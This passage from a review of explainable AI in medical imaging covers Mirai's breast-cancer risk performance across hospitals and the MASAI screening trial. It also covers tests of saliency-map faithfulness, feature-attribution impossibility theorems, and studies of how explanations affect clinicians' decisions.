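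Foundation models may widen the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models. In the autoencoder study, ten readable features recovered much of a foundation model's performance, but ten features is a severe limit, so the study doesn't establish whether the gap is wider. The evidence for interpretable models is better in genetics. Bektaş and Gönen describe a model that predicts tumour volume from the activity of whole biological pathways. It was at least as accurate as random forests and used far fewer features.

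### Mirai in other hospitals

Mirai's accuracy also varies between hospitals, by more than the difference in accuracy between Mirai and AsymMirai. Some of the studies below report a concordance index, which uses the same scale as an AUC but also depends on how soon each woman developed cancer.

| Test of Mirai | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First tests in the US, Sweden and Taiwan | Concordance | 0.76–0.81 |
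| Emory, screening examinations only | Five-year AUC | 0.71 |
| Large American comparison of several models | Five-year AUC | 0.67 |
| English screening, three years before diagnosis | AUC | 0.67 |
| University of Chicago | Five-year AUC | 0.65 |
| Private hospital in Mexico | Concordance | 0.63 |

The first row comes from the review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Part of the decline reflects stricter tests. An earlier evaluation on the Emory data gave Mirai a five-year AUC of 0.76, but it included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed those mammograms, the AUC fell to 0.71. *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* (Mendes, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Chicago, the one-year AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when researchers left out cancers diagnosed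 within six months of the mammogram.

Mirai may be best at detecting those early cancers. In *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?*, Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) tested it on pairs of mammograms from the English screening programme. Its AUC was 0.89 on the images in which radiologists had found the cancer and 0.67 on images of the same women taken three years earlier. They suggest that Mirai predicts risk by picking up early signs of tumours. This would fit with its dependence on differences between the breasts, because a tumour usually starts on one side.

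Mirai's accuracy also depends on the mammography machine. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) reports a concordance of 0.63 for Mexican women imaged on Hologic machines, which produced most of the images in Mirai's earlier tests. On another manufacturer's machines, the concordance was 0.55, barely better than guessing, although that group included only 11 women with cancer. In the American comparison, Mirai still did better than a standard questionnaire-based model, which had an AUC of 0.61. But *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025) reports that among women whose risk Mirai put at 3% or more, only half as many developed cancer as it had predicted.

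Some later results were better. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* describes another black box that reached a five-year AUC of 0.81 on separately collected mammograms, and reports that Mirai did about as well. A hospital can't tell from the published range how accurate Mirai would be on its own patients, so it would need to test the model on them. It would also need to test AsymMirai, which uses Mirai's convolutional network and could fail on the same machines.

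### The case for trials instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never been required to know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that these drugs help patients justifies their use. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a well-run trial. On this view, a hospital that rejected the more accurate model because nobody could follow it would be putting its doctors' wish to understand ahead of the 12 women with missed cancers.

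Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that current explanation methods, including heat maps, can't reliably support decisions about individual patients, and they would rather have developers validate models rigorously on many different groups of patients. They agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are poor grounds for trust, but she would replace black-box models with interpretable ones.

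MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is the best example of such a test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

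The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with standard double reading, define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a demanding measure, because a program can't improve it merely by finding more harmless tumours. The final results appeared in January 2026:

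- There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial's design required only that AI should not do worse.
- Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports.
- Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

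In the programme with 600 cancers, the gain in sensitivity would let screening find about 40 more of them, with no increase in false alarms. No explanation of the AI's scores could have established this, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system should give the trial far more weight than any heat map.

However, MASAI compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that the AI had to be a black box. An interpretable model might have done as well. Radiologists also made the final decisions, so the results reflect how radiologists and the program performed together. The program's marks on the mammogram gave radiologists something to check, although the marks didn't explain the score.

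### What trials leave out

A trial reports averages, which may not apply to the woman of 55 with a surgical scar. Researchers could analyse women with scars separately, as London's supporters might suggest, but the group would probably include too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely. If 3% of the women in MASAI's AI group had had earlier breast surgery, that would be about 1,600 women and, at six cancers per 1,000, roughly ten cancers. One missed cancer more or less would change the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Even a very large trial can't test every circumstance that a radiologist will meet, so a faithful explanation could help. The radiologist has to work out whether the AI's result already reflects the scar, a question that doesn't arise with a drug.

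Populations and equipment also change, as Mirai's results show. Strand argues that developers must validate AI models separately for different populations and for each type of mammography machine. The software changes too. MASAI stopped enrolling women in 2022 and reported its final results in 2026, by which time a hospital might be buying a newer version of the program, whereas a drug would still be the same. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England's health service has begun recruiting for an even larger trial, EDITH, and will invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial will take three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Few companies could afford to repeat that for each new version.

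Developers can combine a trial with a partly interpretable design. In ScreenTrustMRI, the trial of extra MRI scans that Hall reported on, researchers used a model to choose women for the scan. The model gives three separate scores: for underlying risk, for how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and for signs of existing cancer. Strand, whose group developed the model, says this makes it somewhat explainable. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer, a rate of 64 per 1,000. In an earlier Dutch trial, where women were chosen by breast density alone, the rate was 16.5 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the trials took place in different countries, but the model evidently could find women who needed the scan while giving three readable scores.

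London defends black boxes only when good trials have shown that they work, and most products have no public evidence of this kind. Fotopoulos cites a systematic review of more than 900 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market, 717 of them for radiology. The available documents recorded prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of reusing old records, for only 33 of the 717 (5%). Tests of 56 devices (8%) included a human working with the software. Some companies may have run trials without publishing them, but a hospital can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

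## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A trial can establish whether a model finds cancer, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal who had it. Nothing comparable reveals whether an explanation is faithful. To check a heat map of the 55-year-old woman's mammogram directly, someone would need to know why the network actually gave it a score of 85%, and if people knew that, the network would not be a black box. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures a stand-in, something that should be true if the explanation is faithful.

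Innani and colleagues call an explanation "causally valid" if changing the feature it highlights changes the model's output. A pathology map that highlights the edge of the slide could be causally valid and still make no medical sense. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of 124 medical imaging studies, found few standard procedures for evaluating explanations.

### Scrambling the model

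If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and drew a new map after each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should have differed from those of networks trained on correct labels.

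Gradient maps, which show how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when every parameter was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. Grad-CAM's inventors used this combination to bring out the stripes of the "tiger cat". If a radiologist used it to bring out the spikes on a mammogram, the fine detail would come from a map that may not depend on what the network learned.

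Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Spicules are sharp lines, so an edge detector would probably mark them on the woman's mammogram, and a radiologist could easily mistake the result for the network's reasoning.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient while the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values. Because of that multiplication, people could still make out a bird in the map after scrambling, but the pattern of evidence for and against the prediction was unrelated to the original.

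Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays. They applied eight methods to networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but marks whole regions.

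| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Grad-CAM passed every time, which is good evidence that its maps depend on the model. The results for Guided Backprop conflict, perhaps because the pass marks differed. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the model changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this standard may be easy to meet. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes also depends on the task. When the images contained two objects and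 only one determined the label, gradient maps and Guided Backprop both passed.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A program could feed the network's parameters into an arbitrary formula and draw a red patch at whatever location the formula gave. The patch would move each time the parameters were scrambled, so the program would pass even though its maps explained nothing.

### Removing what the map marks

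A deletion test checks whether the marked areas affect the output. The program removes the highest-ranked pixels or patches a few at a time and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked areas first. The score should then rise quickly if the map is faithful. Researchers usually report the area under each score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

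Suppose hiding the red area lowers the woman's score from 85% to 40%. That supports the map only if hiding another area of the same size lowers the score much less. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* included a similar comparison in a test that kept only part of each chest X-ray. Keeping the areas that Grad-CAM ranked highest gave an area under the curve of 0.594, compared with 0.683 for random areas and 0.735 for a variant of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM did worse than random selection by this measure, but its maps looked more focused than the variant's, and the paper advises caution in using the measure. The random areas may have scored higher because scattered pixels give the network a rough view of the whole chest, which a compact patch does not.

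Like LIME, deletion creates unnatural images, so the score may fall because of the black square itself. The tester can blur the area or fill it with healthy tissue instead, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI, warns that results are sensitive to the size of the patches and what replaces them.

The results also depend on which score the tester tracks. Suppose a network wrongly gives a cancer a 70% chance of being benign. If the tester hides the tissue that made it look benign, the "benign" score falls and the "cancer" score rises. A tester who tracks the network's prediction will conclude that the map found important evidence, while one who tracks the correct diagnosis may conclude that the map is wrong because the score rose.

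Small samples add to the uncertainty. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports deletion and insertion scores from 20 images, five for each of four classes. For glaucoma, the area under the curve was lower for deletion (0.331) than for insertion (0.446), as expected. For cataract, it was higher for deletion (0.640) than for insertion (0.618), meaning the model's score stayed slightly higher as the marked areas were removed than as they were added. The paper rightly urges caution, since five images per class are too few to show whether the maps are faithful.

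### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a way around the unnatural images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. A program ranks the pixels of every training and test image using the explanation method.
2. It removes the same share of pixels from each image, for example the top 10%.
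3. It trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The researchers repeat this five times, because training results vary.
4. It does the same with larger shares removed.

The new network was trained on images with gaps, so the gaps themselves should not lower its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels carried useful information. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until the program began removing the informative inputs.

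But ROAR measures a newly trained network rather than the one that someone wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset. Suppose the network at the woman's hospital relies on traces of the scanner, and a map correctly marks them. ROAR removes the traces and trains a new network, which learns to recognise spicules and is just as accurate. The faithful map would get a poor score because the data contained another way to find cancer.

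*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If the program cuts a spiky hole in every mammogram with a spiculated mass, the network can learn to recognise cancer from the shape of the hole.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR to compare explanation methods on a collection of small photographs, and the results differed sharply. Removing up to 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest did not reduce accuracy, and a version of SHAP for neural networks did no better. Removing the areas that Grad-CAM marked did reduce accuracy. However, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method also improved its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR has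 a persistent bias towards blurry maps, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of its good result.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can come closer to knowing the true explanation for a network's output by planting a feature in its training data. They might add a small mark to most of the cancer images and train the network until it relies on the mark. They can confirm this by adding the mark to healthy images and checking whether the network's cancer score rises. If it does, a faithful explanation of the score for a marked image should highlight the mark.

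*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used planted cues to test three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for how much named concepts affect the output, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. These were ineffective when the user didn't know what cue to look for, especially for cues like a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a cue it did not use.

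A blurred background is much like the scanner traces that might have affected the woman's score. The traces could be spread thinly over the whole mammogram, so a heat map would show faint colour everywhere. A radiologist who didn't know about the problem would be unlikely to suspect the scanner from such a map.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes comparing how an explanation method behaves on models that use a cue and models that do not. A developer can do this in the laboratory, but a hospital that buys one finished model has no version without the cue to compare it with.

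Planted cues can also show which features an explanation method highlights. *Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in image lightness, and concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task. This would be a serious fault in mammography, where a bright metal clip left by an earlier biopsy stands out far more than a faint spicule.

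Medical researchers have begun to use simulated data in the same way. *Causal Responsibility Based Explainable AI for Vibrational Spectroscopy* tests explanations of models that diagnose oral and oesophageal disease from how tissue absorbs or scatters light. It starts with simulated spectra, which the researchers consider the strongest test of faithfulness because they know exactly where the distinguishing signal lies. It then moves to laboratory samples and medical data, where the true signal is less certain. This order makes sense because a method that can't find a signal in a simulation is unlikely to find a subtler one in a patient.

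Developers can undermine such tests by training a model to produce explanations that look right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) introduces a benchmark with planted shortcuts to test models trained to match reference explanations. It reports trade-offs between the plausibility of the explanations, their faithfulness and the models' reliance on the shortcuts. It also recommends tests with natural shortcuts, particularly in medical imaging, because planted ones are simpler than real confounders.

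### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The most intuitive test of a heat map is whether it marks the place a doctor would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities in each test image, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's most representative point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods but still fell short of the human benchmark. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, so heat maps may not show spicules well. Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines better when the network's confidence was higher.

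*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found a similar gap with newer tests. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, the networks' figures fell to 32.7% and 22.4%. In the American hospital data used for training, the convolutional network's map located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases. This is less impressive than it seems, because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place.

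Arun and colleagues had measured how well a map can score using position alone. They averaged the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation images into one picture and used it as the "map" for every new patient. For pneumothorax, this picture scored 0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the eight methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. Only XRAI did significantly better than the average picture, on both diseases. But XRAI, whose maps agreed best with the radiologists, had failed the scrambling test on both diseases, which made it one of the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned.

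*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes a stricter control, which compares the score of each marked box with the scores of same-sized boxes placed elsewhere in the image. The paper applies the control to radiologists' boxes too, because part of their score may also come from diseases tending to appear in the same places.

Even with good controls, overlap with a radiologist's outline measures a map's plausibility, or how well it locates disease, rather than its faithfulness. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a confounder that Arun and colleagues mention. A faithful map would highlight the tube, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline, so the map could score poorly.

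| What the network used | What the map marks | Is the map faithful? | Overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collapsed lung | The collapsed lung | Yes | High |
| The tube | The tube | Yes | Low |
| The tube | The collapsed lung | No | High |

A faithful map of this bad network should get a low overlap score, because it would show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Developers who choose the explanation method with the highest overlap may therefore choose one that hides the fault. When overlap is low, they need a removal test to tell whether the network or the map is at fault. Developers who mainly want to locate disease can train a network on outlines instead. In Arun and colleagues' study, such a network scored 0.404 for pneumothorax, well above every heat map.

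### Why the tests disagree

A very small model is enough to make the tests contradict each other. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its output is the larger of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

Let x₁ mean that the mass has spicules and x₂ that it contains suspicious specks of calcium. The patient has both, so the output is 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there, but removing both changes it to 0.

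Suppose a model has two inputs, both present, and either is enough to raise its output from 0 to 1. A test that removes one input at a time gives each input no importance, because the other keeps the output at 1. A test that starts with neither and adds one gives the added input full importance. Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, give each input one half. All three results describe the model correctly, but the first measures whether an input is necessary, the second whether it is sufficient, and the third its average contribution.

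ROAR is also unreliable in this case. If the two signs always occur together in the data, a new network can use either, so accuracy may not fall until the program has removed both. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for inputs that carry identical information.

A second model, with the output min(x₁, x₂), gives 1 only if both signs are present.

| | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
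| Output with both signs | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the spicules | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither sign | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each sign | ½ | ½ |

As in the earlier SHAP example, the shares are identical for both models, so they don't show how differently the models would respond if the radiologist dismissed the spicules as scar tissue.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that shares for single inputs can fail even on extremely simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes giving shares to groups of inputs. Group shares would distinguish the two models here. The max model gets 1 for each sign and −1 for the pair, while the min model gets 1 for the pair and 0 for each sign. However, the number of possible groups doubles with each added input.

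### An impossibility theorem

The max and min models are not a rare exception. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing at telling people how a model would respond to a change. The theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for a reference group μ:

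Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here f is the model, x the patient, X a random member of the reference group and Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ the share of input j. A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone:

if f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = Φ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ)

Even with both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust SHAP, an input's share may not show whether changing that input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a patient's blood marker is 50 and the doctor wants to know whether lowering it to 45 would lower the predicted risk. As the marker goes from 45 to 55, the risk rises from 45% to 55% in model A and falls from 55% to 45% in model B. Both models give this patient a risk of 50%, and they differ outside that range in a way that makes the average risk in the reference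 group 30% for each. If the marker is the only input, completeness forces its share to be 50 − 30 = 20 points in both models. The doctor therefore can't tell from the share whether lowering the marker would reduce the predicted risk, as in A, or raise it, as in B. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

Now suppose the doctor adopts a rule for guessing from the shares which kind of model this is. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance that the rule is right over all models that behave like B near the patient, and specificity the lowest chance over all models that behave like A. The theorem states that for any such rule

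specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip is already right half the time for each kind of model. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every B-like model, its guaranteed accuracy for A-like models is at most 10%.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that some of the reference group lies outside the narrow range the doctor is asking about. It also assumes that, for any chosen behavior inside that range, the family of models includes one that behaves that way there and follows straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

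The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple formulas and trained networks. For a family of one-input formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs that had little effect. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

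The results for tabular data are more relevant to cancer care than the image results, because cancer researchers use SHAP most often on tabular data. The image tests examined the effects of single pixels in small pictures, and radiologists don't need to know the effect of one pixel.

Three situations escape the theorem. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns only a tiny change, the gradient gives the right answer. And anyone who can run the model many times can simply make the change and see what happens. For one input, the chance of detecting that the model responds to it is

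1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of runs, ε the smallest change in output that matters, δ the size of the change in the input, and L a limit on how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs, so this works only for narrow questions.

Additive models, such as the one for pneumonia deaths, also avoid the problem in practice. Their shares are no more informative than SHAP's, but a doctor can see from the marker's whole curve whether it rises or falls at 50.

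*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a second theorem, that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) when the inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two equally accurate models use the same two correlated blood values, but one relies mainly on the first and the other mainly on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. A hospital that retrains its model every year should therefore expect a faithful ranking to change sometimes, even if the patients and the model's accuracy stay the same.

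### What practitioners do when explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. The data scientists cared less about the exact size of each input's contribution than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

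The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One measure, feature agreement, is the overlap between two lists of the k most important inputs:

feature agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) ÷ k

On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, this agreement was fairly high, but it could not have fallen below 0.6, because the network had only seven inputs and any two lists of five must share at least three. Comparing the order of the inputs was a harder test. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants.

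Agreement was worse for a network that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient map ranked pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

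In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how new it was. Another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements at work. Of these, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study is small, but it suggests that the explanation in a patient's file could depend on one data scientist's favourite software.

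Correct methods can disagree because they answer different questions, as removal and Shapley values do for the max model, so a report should state which question its method answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be unfaithful. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations, so a regulator can't trust a vendor's explanation just because it is consistent.

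### Combining the tests

Since each test can mislead, recent medical benchmarks use several and report the results separately. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from 2026, uses synthetic mammograms in which the exact position of every lesion is known. It gives separate scores for consistency, plausibility and fidelity (its word for faithfulness). To measure consistency, it changes the radiation dose or rotates the image and checks how much the heat map changes. If the map moves when the dose changes slightly, it may be unreliable, or it may faithfully reflect a network that is sensitive to dose. The tester therefore has to check whether the network's score also changed.

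*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies three tests to heat maps for chest X-rays. The first compares a map's overlap with a marked area against its overlap with shifted and randomly placed boxes. The second compares the map with radiologists' outlines. The third covers each image one patch at a time, running the model 256 times, to check whether the highlighted patches affect the output. Every vision-language model tested (one that takes in images and answers in words) failed at least one test. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. This is the best evidence here that heat maps can describe an ordinary medical classifier reasonably well, although covering patches produces unnatural images.

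These results are averages over many patients, but the radiologist has to judge one mammogram. For the woman of 55, a direct experiment would be more useful than a general score for the heat map. A technician could replace the surgical scar with ordinary tissue from elsewhere in the same breast and run the model again, then repeat this with several other areas as a control. If the 85% fell to 30% only when the scar was missing, the radiologist would have good reason to discount the score. If it stayed at 85%, the scar might be irrelevant, or the model might behave like the max example and need only one of two suspicious features. To distinguish these possibilities, the technician would have to compare the scores after removing the scar alone, the mass alone, and both together.

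## What explanations do to doctors' decisions

A faithful explanation helps the woman of 55 only if it improves what her radiologist decides. The EU's duty of human oversight assumes that a professional who can interpret an output will catch its errors. Suppose the model's 85% comes mainly from the old surgical scar, and a faithful heat map colours the scar red. The radiologist then has to take four steps:

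1. Notice: look at the map and see that the red area lies on the scar.
2. Understand: realise that red marks the tissue that raised the score, which may not be where a cancer is.
3. Judge: decide that a scar is a poor reason for a score of 85%.
4. Overrule: set the score aside and rely on the other evidence.

Radiologists miss the error if they fail at any step. If they managed each of the four steps 80% of the time, they would catch about 41% of such errors (0.8⁴).

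Doctors don't always consider an AI's explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) note in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that participants mostly ignored the explanations in the only earlier large study of them for magnified skin images. Overruling the AI can also be hard, because a radiologist who overrules a correct warning may have to face a jury.

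### A model that detected age instead of pneumonia

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested all four steps together. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published the experiment in JAMA in 2023, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

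Each participant saw nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two came without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model was sound in three of the six AI cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to see heat maps as well as the model's outputs.

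Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so chance could explain the whole difference. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

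These maps should have been easy to reject because they highlighted bone, whose density reflects age, rather than the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The results don't show which step failed. Participants may have overlooked the bone, misunderstood the colours, or seen the problem and trusted the model anyway. A hospital could probably train its staff to read the colours, but that training may help less with those who understood the map and still deferred to the model. The participants also worked from written cases instead of examining real patients, so they may have taken less care than they would on a ward.

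### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Chanda and colleagues tested a better kind of explanation on melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer. Their model works like a concept bottleneck. It looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of the disease. Dermatologists had outlined these features in the training images. The display labels each feature and outlines the area where the model found it. The team avoided coloured heat maps because the dermatologists they consulted said the colours hid the lesion.

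The study's 116 participants each diagnosed about 15 lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
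| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Adding reasons did not significantly change accuracy (P = 0.34), but it raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by an average of 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could be due to chance, because its confidence interval (−1.2 to 10.9 points) includes zero.

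Participants also did not trust the model's diagnoses more when it was more confident. In the last round, the display showed the model's confidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average trust rating was 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

The benefit of the reasons depended slightly on skill. Participants who took part in scientific discussions about skin imaging gained more from the reasons. Those who rarely did such imaging were the most accurate with the plain diagnosis and lost the most when reasons were added. A list of technical features may help only doctors who know the terms well enough to check them.

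*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up eye-tracking study, found that explanations improved accuracy slightly. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the AI gave only a diagnosis and 82.7% when it also gave an explanation (P = 0.013), a gain of about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. This version of the AI displayed only the reason the model was most confident about, which may have made it easier to use.

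However, every dermatologist saw the reasons in the second round, on lesions they had already diagnosed. The team argues that doctors remember few medical images, but a second look could improve a diagnosis even if the doctor doesn't remember the first. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much of the 2.8 points came from the reasons.

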